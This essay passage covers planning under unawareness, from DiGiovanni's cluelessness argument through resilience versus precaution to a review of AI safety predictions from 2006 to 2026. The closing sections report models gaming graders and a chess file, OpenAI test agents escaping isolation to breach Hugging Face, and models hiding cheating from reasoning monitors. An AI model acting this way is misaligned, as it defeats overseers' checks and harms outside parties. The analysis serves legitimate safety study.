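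### DiGiovanni's argument for suspending judgement

The philosopher Joe Roussos argued in a 2021 talk that unawareness is an especially serious problem for longtermists. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has since developed the objection at length in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He considers people who want the best total consequences for everyone their actions might affect, anywhere and at any time, and concludes that this aim gives them no reason to prefer any plan to any other.

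DiGiovanni argues that people can describe the far future only in broad terms, such as "AI systems take over", and that each description covers an enormous number of possible worlds, some much better than others. Worlds that fit none of the descriptions fall into the catch-all. The evidence does not determine how good any of these categories is on average, or how a plan changes its probability. Any single number would be arbitrary, so he calculates a plan's expected value under every set of numbers consistent with the evidence. He counts one plan as better than another only if its expected value is higher under every set. He thinks that no plan meets this standard once people count effects over all time.

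He illustrates this with work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have goals of their own. In one example, the work has these effects, with values in arbitrary units:

| Long-term outcome | Change in probability | Value, first version | Value, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | −2 percentage points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Humans with good values stay in charge | +1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
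| Humans with bad values stay in charge | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total effect of the work** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The two versions differ only in the value given to a future run by well-meaning humans, and that value determines whether the work does good or harm. DiGiovanni calls his figures wild guesses, but he thinks nobody has grounds to exclude either version. He also gives examples in which the values stay the same but it is uncertain whether the work would make a takeover less likely. For instance, the work might make AI companies complacent.

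Nobody knows whether unimagined benefits, like those of Iceland's power station, are larger than unimagined harms, like those of Australia's toads. DiGiovanni argues that this doesn't justify assuming they cancel out, because not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that its average is zero. People do have some evidence about the direction, but it conflicts. New technologies have often done harm that nobody foresaw, which is a reason for pessimism. But people may also notice the risks of acting more readily than the risks of doing nothing, which is a reason for optimism. He sees no principled way to weigh these against each other.

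For the same reason, DiGiovanni does not think the plans are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice, but plans that nobody can compare remain just as hard to compare after a small improvement. Suspending judgement is no argument for doing nothing, because doing nothing is another plan that nobody can rank. He adds that people may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

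### Fewer deaths by 2046

Most public safety plans have a much narrower aim than the one DiGiovanni attacks. A health ministry might want to minimize epidemic deaths in its own country before the end of 2046. It does not have to decide whether humans or AI systems would run a better galaxy, so the figure that reversed the result in the table would not affect its decision.

The ministry can apply DiGiovanni's test to this aim. Suppose again that the vaccine factories have an advantage of 2,000 lives in the listed outcomes. The staff disagree about the probability of the catch-all, but all put it between 1% and 20%. If they also agree that the unlisted outcomes could change the comparison by at most 5,000 lives either way, the factories' overall advantage is at least 0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 5,000, or 600 lives. The factories are better for every set of numbers within these ranges, so the ministry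 can choose them without settling the disagreement.

If the unlisted outcomes could change the comparison by 20,000 lives, the result ranges from an advantage of 5,600 lives to a disadvantage of 2,400. The ministry then cannot rank the plans under DiGiovanni's rule. A limited aim makes a ranking possible but does not guarantee one.

DiGiovanni agrees that people can compare actions with modest aims. Someone eating a sandwich can dismiss the possibility that it will kill them for a reason they haven't imagined, because they understand sandwiches well enough and have eaten thousands. He thinks the length of time matters less than how well people understand how events could unfold. Choosing the height of a sea wall for 2046 is close to eating a sandwich in this respect, but planning for AI may not be, even over just the next ten years.

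Choosing a limited aim also means ignoring later harms. A plan could save many lives before 2046 and cause a disaster in 2050, and the ministry's calculation would count only the lives saved. The ministry has decided not to let a possibility it cannot assess determine what it does about epidemics, although it has not shown that such a disaster is unlikely. It can defend that decision by pointing to its duty to the people it serves, but this defence is not open to someone concerned only with the total good over all time.

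### What chess players have that planners lack

Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited replies to DiGiovanni in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, one of the selected essays, objects that there is no clear line between understanding a problem well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it too poorly. DiGiovanni answers that people understand a problem too poorly when their ranking of the options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is usable, and only one of the ministry's two calculations gives a ranking that depends on such choices.

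Other critics drew a comparison with chess. A weak player may see only two moves ahead and have no idea which move a grandmaster would prefer, but still have a good reason to move a piece, such as protecting the king. These critics argue that people can likewise have good reasons to reduce a known danger without knowing how an ideal reasoner would judge the total consequences.

Protecting the king is a good reason for a chess move because players have found over many games that it helps them win. Health ministries have comparable evidence that vaccination and early warning prevent deaths, so the comparison with chess works well when the aim is limited to preventing deaths. It gives much less support to plans for improving the whole future, because nobody has seen the final result of such an attempt.

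A more technical version of the reply treats unawareness as unfinished thinking. In chess, everything a player has overlooked follows from the rules and the position on the board, so more calculation would reveal it. Chess programs have to decide when to stop calculating. Stockfish, the leading one, calculates for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing than when it has settled.

Planners could apply a similar rule. Let v be the present estimate of how much better plan A is than plan B, and s the typical distance by which further thought would move that estimate. If planners have no reason to expect the estimate to move in one direction rather than the other, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that further thought would reverse the ranking:

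chance of a reversal ≤ 1/(1 + (v/s)²)

If the factories' advantage is 2,000 lives and more thought would typically move it by 1,000, the chance of a reversal is at most 20%. If more thought would typically move it by only 500, the chance is at most about 6%. Planners can estimate the typical change from how much their recent ideas have changed the advantage. If each new consideration has mattered less than the one before, they can probably stop soon.

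This is a sensible rule for deciding when a committee has talked long enough. It would have helped the conservationist, who could have thought of native plants by considering what moths eat. But it works only for conclusions that people could reach from what they already know, not for discoveries such as penicillin. The estimate of s has the same weakness as the Good–Turing estimate, since a run of small surprises is poor evidence about the next one if a new technology arrives first.

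Chess programmers can also test whether their stopping rule works. They let the program play many games, count the wins and adjust the settings. The rules do not change between games, both players can see every piece, and each game has a clear result. A twenty-year plan that starts in 2026 gives one result, in 2046, and nobody can replay the two decades with the other plan.

Parts of a plan can give faster feedback, which helps people correct the plan. A hospital can hold an outbreak drill and discover within a day that nobody has the key to the storeroom, although a drill can test only the emergencies that someone has thought to rehearse. Software companies pay outsiders to break into their systems, and they sometimes find a weakness that nobody on the staff had imagined. Within about a decade of starting its Thames plan, the Environment Agency learned that it would have to raise the upstream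 walls earlier than planned.

Planners could also record each new consideration that changes their ranking of two plans, how far it moved the estimate, and whether they could have thought of it earlier. After ten years they would have some evidence about how often their rankings reverse. DiGiovanni makes a similar proposal for forecasting, to compare how well different methods hold up in fields where such reversals are common and in fields where they are rare.

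## Resilience or prevention when harm cannot be undone

The Environment Agency could correct its plan for the Thames because London had survived until the new figures came in. Planners who expect surprises can rely on such corrections and invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep or regain essential functions. They can also try to prevent the worst surprises by restricting the activities that might cause them. Most governments do some of both, but in AI policy a measure that helps with one can make the other harder.

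### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, but their policy argument starts from the claim that nobody has a sound way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can price a car policy from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. A poker player can work out the odds of a hand without records, because the deck and the rules provide a precise model. AI risk has neither a reference class nor a precise model, so any probability is a personal judgement, and these judgements often differ by a factor of ten or more.

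Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can find a compromise between people who fear a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans, and people who consider AI an ordinary technology. Guarding against a superintelligence means concentrating control of AI in a few hands, but protection against terrorists or companies with too much power often requires spreading AI more widely so that more people can defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want robust policies, which would be useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

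They build on a framework from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology.

| Approach | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Estimate the risk in advance and reduce it to an acceptable level | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Restrict the technology until someone has shown that it is safe | Modifying a flu virus |
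| Liability | Make those responsible pay for harm after it happens | A crash involving a self-driving car |
| Resilience | Let people use the technology, watch for harm, and prepare to limit it and recover | Artificial intelligence |

Toxicologists can test a chemical on cells and animals before anyone sells it. Marchant and Stevens think nobody can anticipate AI's risks that well, and would rather monitor it and build in "kill switches" that disable harmful applications. They compare resilience to a power company's preparations for a storm, which aim to limit how many homes lose electricity and then to reconnect them quickly.

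Marchant and Stevens favored precaution for flu research because an escaped modified virus might do irreversible harm. A superintelligence that escaped human control might too, but in 2017 they considered that danger too diffuse and distant to justify giving up the benefits of AI. They therefore chose resilience for AI partly because of a forecast, although they recommend resilience precisely where forecasts are unreliable. They also accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. According to an ASU College of Law summary of their article, resilience should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution.

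Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They call the measures in three of these groups "no regret" policies, because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. The first group protects society in general, for example by supporting a free press. The second gives governments the capacity to act, for example by hiring more technical experts. The third deals with AI more directly, through measures such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

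The remaining measures include encouraging developers to release their models openly. If AI is a normal technology, open release lets more people build defences and prevents everyone from depending on one company's product. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

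A government can stop encouraging open releases, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Open release therefore fails Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, since it could do lasting harm if their main assumption is wrong. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies also fails, because it could do harm if the assumption is right. Only the "no regret" policies pass. These would help people notice a dangerous system and defend against it, but they would not stop anyone from building one.

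### The arithmetic of ruin

Some losses are unrecoverable, so nobody can learn from them and try again. Small risks of such a loss add up over repeated exposures or over the years of a plan. If the risk is 1% each time, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is less than 1%.

A high average gain does not change this. Suppose a fund grows by 5% in every round it survives, but has a 1% chance in each round of losing everything for good. On average it grows by nearly 4% a round, and after 100 rounds the average fund is 48 times its original size. Yet 63% of funds have nothing left. The average comes entirely from the other 37%, which have grown about 130-fold.

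*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a narrow rule. Anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity suspected of risking ruin for society as a whole must show with near-certainty that it is safe. The rule applies only to harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through the whole system. For everything else, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits.

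They think it is useless to wait for evidence of ruin, because by the time it arrives it is too late to act. They also think doubts about a scientific model are a reason for more caution. Someone who distrusts climate models, for example, should allow for a wider range of outcomes, including some worse than the models predict.

Planners must then identify systemic dangers before any harm has occurred. Taleb and colleagues propose examining how the parts of a system are connected, which can show whether even an unknown harm would spread. They conclude that their rule does not cover nuclear power in small quantities, because a reactor accident, however serious, stays local. They argue that it does cover genetically modified crops, because the crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two, and because so much food contains ingredients made from these crops.

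The connections show how far harm could spread, but not whether these plants would cause any. Wheat and paracetamol are also found almost everywhere, and they haven't ruined us. To argue that these plants could, one needs some idea of how. Taleb and colleagues point to monoculture, growing a single crop over large areas, where one fault could affect an entire harvest. That could cause a terrible famine, but most people would probably survive and could plant something else.

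Their arithmetic also assumes that the risk stays the same with each exposure. If the first exposure carried a 1% risk and people learned enough from each one to halve the risk of the next, they would have a 98% chance of surviving an endless series. The case against a dangerous activity is therefore much weaker if people can learn from its near misses.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so that no benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. But doing without a technology can also lead to ruin, for example if it would have stopped a pandemic. When both options risk infinite harm, comparing their expected harms gives no answer, as in Wilkinson's Aquila game. Comparing the chances of survival is more useful. Suppose a technology adds a 1% risk of ruin but reduces a separate risk from 5% to 2%. The chance of survival is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, with the technology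 and 95% without it, so a cautious government would go ahead.

### One black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom attributes the fact that people have not yet drawn one to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot undo an invention, so a single black ball could destroy civilisation.

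In the main example of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would fail, because scientists abroad would soon make the same discovery. Governments could try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but extortionists and nihilists would destroy many cities first. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Szilard could not have known this when he first thought of the chain reaction.

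Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event that kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts global economic output by more than half for over a decade.

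Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. General protection would require much stronger policing and global governance. For some biological inventions, it would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, perhaps before the invention exists. He also suggests narrower measures against particular dangers. A few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, for example, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

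Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well short of extinction. If 15% of humanity died, the survivors would probably know exactly what had gone wrong. In his story about Szilard, though, they could do little with that knowledge, because the method would be public and the materials would be everywhere. To be resilient, survivors must therefore be able to prevent a repeat as well as understand what happened.

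### The dangers of prevention

A ban can stop people from learning how to make a technology safe. Marchant and Stevens object that precaution usually ignores the risks of doing without a technology, and that its strictest versions block a technology permanently, because nobody can learn whether it is safe until someone uses it. They quote the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that people discover safety by trial and error. A ban on modifying viruses might prevent an accident, but it might also delay a vaccine. Marchant and Stevens find a step-by-step version of precaution more reasonable, in which developers proceed cautiously with the aim of using the technology safely if possible.

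This objection is strongest when an experiment can go wrong without doing much damage. Trial and error has made aircraft much safer because an accident destroys one aircraft and leaves wreckage for investigators to study. It is a poor way to find out whether a modified flu virus can cause a pandemic, because the trial itself could start one.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI to a few developers would also be dangerous, because it would create single points of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in an AI model that everyone relied on could be just as widespread. Restrictions would also keep outside researchers from studying the most capable models. As training became cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the restrictions, and a single leak could undo them.

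Worldwide surveillance has several of the features that Taleb and colleagues associate with ruin. It would work from the top down and connect every country, and the people in charge could use it to stop anyone from dismantling it. A government that adopted it as a precaution might create a tyranny that nobody could remove.

A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, defends him by pointing out that he also discusses these dangers. The reader quotes his view that the case for surveillance and global governance is about as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. That is reasonable, but it requires a probability of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can supply. Measures such as monitoring DNA orders are easier to defend because they are cheap and governments can repeal them, so they can be worthwhile even if the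 danger is unlikely.

### Protecting a plant from hazards that are not on the list

Engineers have long protected aircraft and power stations from failures they could not describe in advance, and the online textbook AI Safety Book recommends applying the same principles to AI. The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on March 11, 2011, shows how these principles can help and how they fail.

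An earthquake cut the station off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started to power the cooling pumps. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

The station had redundant generators, but they were not separate enough. Suppose each of two generators has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. Adding a one-in-1,000 chance of a flood that disables both raises the total to about 11 in 10,000. A third generator in the same basement would reduce it only to about 10 in 10,000, while moving one of the original two uphill, out of the flood's reach, would reduce it to about 1.1 in 10,000. At Fukushima, one air-cooled generator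 on higher ground survived and powered the cooling of two other reactors.

A safety margin protects against errors in the estimate of a hazard. The Onagawa nuclear power station was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the centre of the 2011 earthquake, but its owners had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, much higher than their early tsunami estimates required. The ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake and the wave reached about 13 metres, so the margin was just enough.

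Engineers also design parts to be fail-safe, so that they go into a safe state if they break or lose power. In many reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, which fall into the core and stop the chain reaction if the electricity fails. Shutting down the reactors was not enough at Fukushima because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops, and someone has to keep cooling it. Likewise, a kill switch for an AI system is not enough to prevent harm if a hospital or a power grid has come to depend on that system.

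No single protection is reliable enough, so engineers use defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quoted in Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), defines this as using several independent layers of defence so that safety never depends on one alone.

A plant's design basis is the set of events it must be able to withstand. Fukushima's included a tsunami of less than 6 metres, but the wave that struck was more than twice as high. In 2008 the company that ran the station had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it had not built defences against one. The disaster was therefore the kind of surprise that Aven attributes to dismissing a known risk as negligible.

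In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis. Operators first use installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators from protected stores on the site. If the emergency continues, they can get more from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which are meant to deliver within 24 hours. Plants keep spare sets of the portable equipment and have more than one place to connect it, in case debris blocks one.

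The order requires plants to maintain essential functions, such as cooling the fuel, no matter what has disabled the normal equipment. A portable pump works equally well after a flood, a storm or an accident nobody has thought of. Hospitals can prepare for failures of AI in the same way by practising how to treat patients without it.

This kind of preparation works only if the danger develops slowly enough for people to respond. At a nuclear plant, installed batteries and pumps give the crew some hours to act, but the crew must survive and be able to reach the equipment. Intelligent opponents are harder to guard against than natural hazards because a hacker, or an AI system pursuing the wrong goal, can search for a weakness that all the layers of defence share, whereas a tsunami hits a weak point only by chance.

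### Kolt's principles for AI law

Kolt, a legal scholar, applies similar ideas to what he calls algorithmic black swans, which are large-scale harms that could arise when people widely adopt unsafe AI. His examples include attacks on aviation systems and the gradual erosion of trust in democratic institutions. Many of these would be grey swans in Taleb's sense, because people can already name the kind of harm. Kolt proposes five principles for regulators:

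1. They should try to anticipate and reduce large-scale harm.
2. They should use varied strategies that are unlikely to fail together.
3. Their methods should keep working as AI systems become more numerous and complex.
4. They should keep testing new kinds of regulation.
5. They should give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits.

To anticipate harm, regulators need to know what the latest systems can do. Kolt suggests that they test the systems themselves, require developers to disclose audit results, and protect employees who report dangers. He prefers early action partly because it keeps later options open, whereas compensation cannot undo a catastrophe.

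Kolt's second principle is defence in depth for the law. Chip makers could vet their customers, developers could limit how people use their models, and several regulators could share the work. He also likes the idea of private auditors who compete for AI companies' business under public supervision. This would bring in more expertise, but competing auditors could all fail for the same reason. Before the 2008 financial crash, credit-rating agencies competed for the business of the banks whose products they rated, and they gave top ratings to many products that later collapsed.

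As AI systems multiply, human officials will not be able to check every decision. Kolt therefore expects regulators to need almost as much AI as the companies they oversee. But if the regulators' tools were built on the same models as the companies' systems, they might miss the same faults.

The fifth principle could change a decision. Suppose a safety rule costs £1 billion and has a 99% chance of preventing £300 million of harm and a 1% chance of preventing £50 billion. Its average benefit is about £800 million, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the regulator gives the £50 billion case double weight, the benefit rises to about £1.3 billion and the rule passes. But someone has to choose that weight and reject far-fetched disaster stories of the kind that worried Tetlock and colleagues.

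### Whether there will be a second chance

Resilience is a sound strategy if a surprise would leave survivors who could learn from it and act on what they learned. Planners cannot be certain whether an event they have not imagined would leave such survivors, but they can often find out something about the technology that might cause it.

Planners can check whether barriers would stop harm from spreading, as Taleb and colleagues propose, and whether the harm would spread faster than people could respond. They can also ask whether anyone could withdraw the technology, since nobody can recall an escaped virus or a published AI model the way an operator can shut down a reactor.

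The hardest thing to establish is whether small failures would come before a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor think they would, because an AI system has to prove reliable at less important tasks before anyone lets it make important decisions, and a system that misunderstands its instructions would fail at those tasks. They compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that research can likewise show whether the risk from misaligned AI is real.

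The asteroid moved the same way whether or not astronomers were watching it, but an AI system might behave well in tests and cause harm only after people had given it more power. Its success in minor tasks would then be misleading, like the turkey's thousand days of good meals. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings.

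Developers could test this confidence by training models to conceal a harmful goal and measuring how often independent testers, who do not know which models have one, find it. If the testers usually failed, nobody should count on small failures to give warning. If they usually succeeded, that would support the case for resilience, although a planted goal might be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

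When people cannot tell whether a harm could be undone, they can at least avoid making irreversible decisions early. *Resilience to Unexpected Impacts of Emerging Risks* (Florin, 2018) recommends combining precaution with resilience when a threat is poorly understood but could be severe, so that people can still reverse critical decisions. One way to do this is to release an AI model in stages before publishing its weights.

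## AI safety planning from 2006 to 2026 as a test

In August 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, finished a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which came out in 2008 as a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He could find "no existing major works to cite" on the subject. He wanted people to work out how to give an AI beneficial goals before anyone built one with general intelligence, and he thought the groundwork would take years. Twenty years have now passed since he drafted this long-horizon safety plan.

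Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, formally published in 2008) argued that even an AI system with harmless goals will do harm unless people design it carefully. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such ideas to a much wider audience. In a review, Brundage (2015) summarised the book's subject as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that discussing such extreme cases could lead to needless speculation. They described five ways ordinary machine learning could cause accidents, and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot.

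The claims below have no dates or probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them. Each mark is a judgement of how well the claim describes what AI systems and their developers had done by October 2026. "Untested" means the claim concerns systems more capable than any that exist.

| Claim | Source | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| People will build AI by an "accretion of working algorithms", without deep understanding | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Borne out |
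| Reward hacking is "likely to become more common" | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Borne out |
| AI systems will seek resources and access as a means to other goals | Omohundro, 2008 | Partly borne out |
| "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security" | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Partly borne out |
| A machine will not automatically do what its makers mean | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Partly borne out |
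| "The raw materials for AI are already everywhere", so a small project could build it | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Wrong so far |
| A self-improving AI could make "a huge jump in intelligence" | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Untested |
| An AI could behave well while weak and turn on people once it is strong | Bostrom, 2014 | Untested |

### Systems that exploit flaws in their objectives

Reward hacking happens when a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. They expected reward hacking to become more common as AI agents became more complex. Designers usually have to reward something they can measure, such as visible dirt, and the measure may no longer match what they want once a system pursues it hard enough. A complex system also has more bugs for an agent to exploit.

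Some evidence already supported the prediction in 2016. In an earlier experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

Evaluators now find reward hacking in systems that write software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 on a test in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program. The model's program instead found the answer that the grading software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. This is the clearest success in the table, but it is the kind meliorists would expect, since people could already see the problem in simpler systems and had good reasons to think it would grow.

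### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI gave two descriptions of the models' behaviour that seem to conflict but can both be right. In July it said that they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 26, called their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The models were pursuing a result on the test, while the people running it wanted to measure a skill. This was reward hacking whether the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data, as early reports said, or mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, as METR concluded in August.

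The incident supports a modest version of Omohundro's argument. Nobody gave the models the goal of entering another company's computers, but access was useful for their actual goal. His full claim, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, is much broader: sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" would by default have incentives to gather computing power and other resources. They described the arguments for this as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". One incident cannot establish a claim about every design, especially as these models were taking a hacking test under reduced safeguards.

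Critics had doubted that the argument applied to real systems. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) summarises it with the example of a chess computer that would threaten anything in the way of its winning, including people. No chess program had behaved like that. But in 2025 Palisade Research, another organisation that tests AI, told language models to beat a strong chess program, and some of them altered the file that recorded the position. These models did not threaten anyone or collect resources for later use, but they did try to win by a means other than playing moves, which an ordinary chess program cannot do.

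The attack also showed that isolating a system can fail, though one escape does not prove Yudkowsky's claim that every barrier will fail. But developers run their agents so often that even a good barrier may not be enough. If a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is about 63%. Amodei and colleagues had recommended isolation as one precaution among several and warned that engineers could not expect to catch every bug.

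They had also suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses that a developer deliberately leaves in place and monitors so that it can stop any agent that exploits one. OpenAI had similar warnings without planting any weaknesses. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour that led to the attack emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and OpenAI judged the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on them.

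Small failures therefore came before a larger one, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they did not help because the company did not respond in time. Outsiders know about the earlier warnings mainly from OpenAI itself. It asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis, but the analysis covered only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

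### Telling a machine what people value

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learned to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and then making human happiness their basic goal. Yudkowsky objected that a machine might learn to treat a tiny picture of a smiling face the same as a happy person. It would seem to work as long as it could produce smiles only by helping people, but a superintelligent version might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

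In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with one type of neural network. He also found it absurd that a system could be generally intelligent yet fail so badly at recognising people and their emotions.

Yudkowsky supported his argument with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it passed their tests but failed the Army's. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal. In *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Ed Fredkin says the story comes from him. At a talk about half a century earlier, he had suggested from the audience that a network was only distinguishing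 sunny pictures from cloudy ones. In his version, the tanks were in the sunny picture.

This type of failure is real, even if the best-known example is doubtful. But Hibbard was largely right about recognition. Current language models can distinguish a happy person from a drawing of one, and they can discuss at length what people mean by "happy". The difficulty now is getting a system to act on what it has learned. METR observed in 2025 that models could describe what their designers intended and still exploit the scoring.

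Bostrom's warning about an AI that behaves well until it is strong is harder to assess. Developers have reported that some models can recognise when they are being tested, which such an AI would need to do. No system has yet been powerful enough to show whether an AI would stop behaving well once it was strong.

### A sudden jump by a small project

Yudkowsky compared an AI that improves its own design to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The chain reaction could not sustain itself until the 57th layer. Below that point, each atom that split caused fewer than one other to split on average, and above it, slightly more than one. Let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. One improvement then leads to

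total improvements = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is less than 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k). Yudkowsky's example of a value just below the threshold was 0.9994, for which the total never exceeds about 1,700. At 1.0006, the total reaches about 670,000 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. Someone watching k rise smoothly would have little warning of this difference.

The formula counts improvements but not the time they take. Neutrons pass from atom to atom in a fraction of a second, whereas a round of improvement that needs a new AI model may take months. The formula also assumes that k is constant, although improvements may become harder to find after the easiest ones have been made.

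No jump like this has happened. Progress has come in steps, from several large companies that have stayed fairly close to one another in capability. *How far can AI jump*, an early critique, gave a better description. It argued that if human-level AI arrives incrementally, other projects will probably be close behind, and that a project will tend to slow itself down if it stops sharing information to protect its lead.

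People who expect a jump can answer that the threshold still lies ahead. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggests that something may "click" once AI systems have better long-term memory or can keep learning. Nobody can rule this out, but planners can't test the claim if every year without a jump is taken to mean only that the threshold is further on. Its supporters could make it testable by naming a measurement that should change before the jump.

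They would also have to keep their definitions fixed. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" even for cases in which humans still do almost all of the work. The prediction has come true in that sense, because developers already use AI to write code for their next models, but not in Yudkowsky's sense of an AI that could rewrite itself from scratch.

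He had assumed that very large jumps were possible partly because he considered this the conservative assumption. It is conservative for choosing a safeguard, which should still work if there is no time to correct it. But it can be a bad assumption for choosing what to study, because it gives researchers little reason to prepare experiments on the weaker systems that might come first. Weaker systems did come first, and much of what people now know about AI safety comes from testing them.

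### What the plans left out

Early planners did not anticipate that AI would acquire general abilities by learning to predict human writing. That development made some of their proposed work nearly useless, at least so far. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI might keep its goals stable by proving that each change to its own code was correct, much as engineers prove that a computer chip will work. Such a proof needs an exact statement of the goal, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can find such a statement among them. Learning from text also made it unexpectedly easier to teach an AI what people value, because human writing already contains a great deal about it.

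Another unplanned advantage is that many models now write out their reasoning in readable language before they answer. People can check this reasoning for signs of trouble, which makes monitoring easier than planners expected. Yudkowsky had told designers not to rely on being able to monitor an AI against its will, and this is still good advice. Developers can lose the advantage through their own training methods. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning helped them catch it cheating. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

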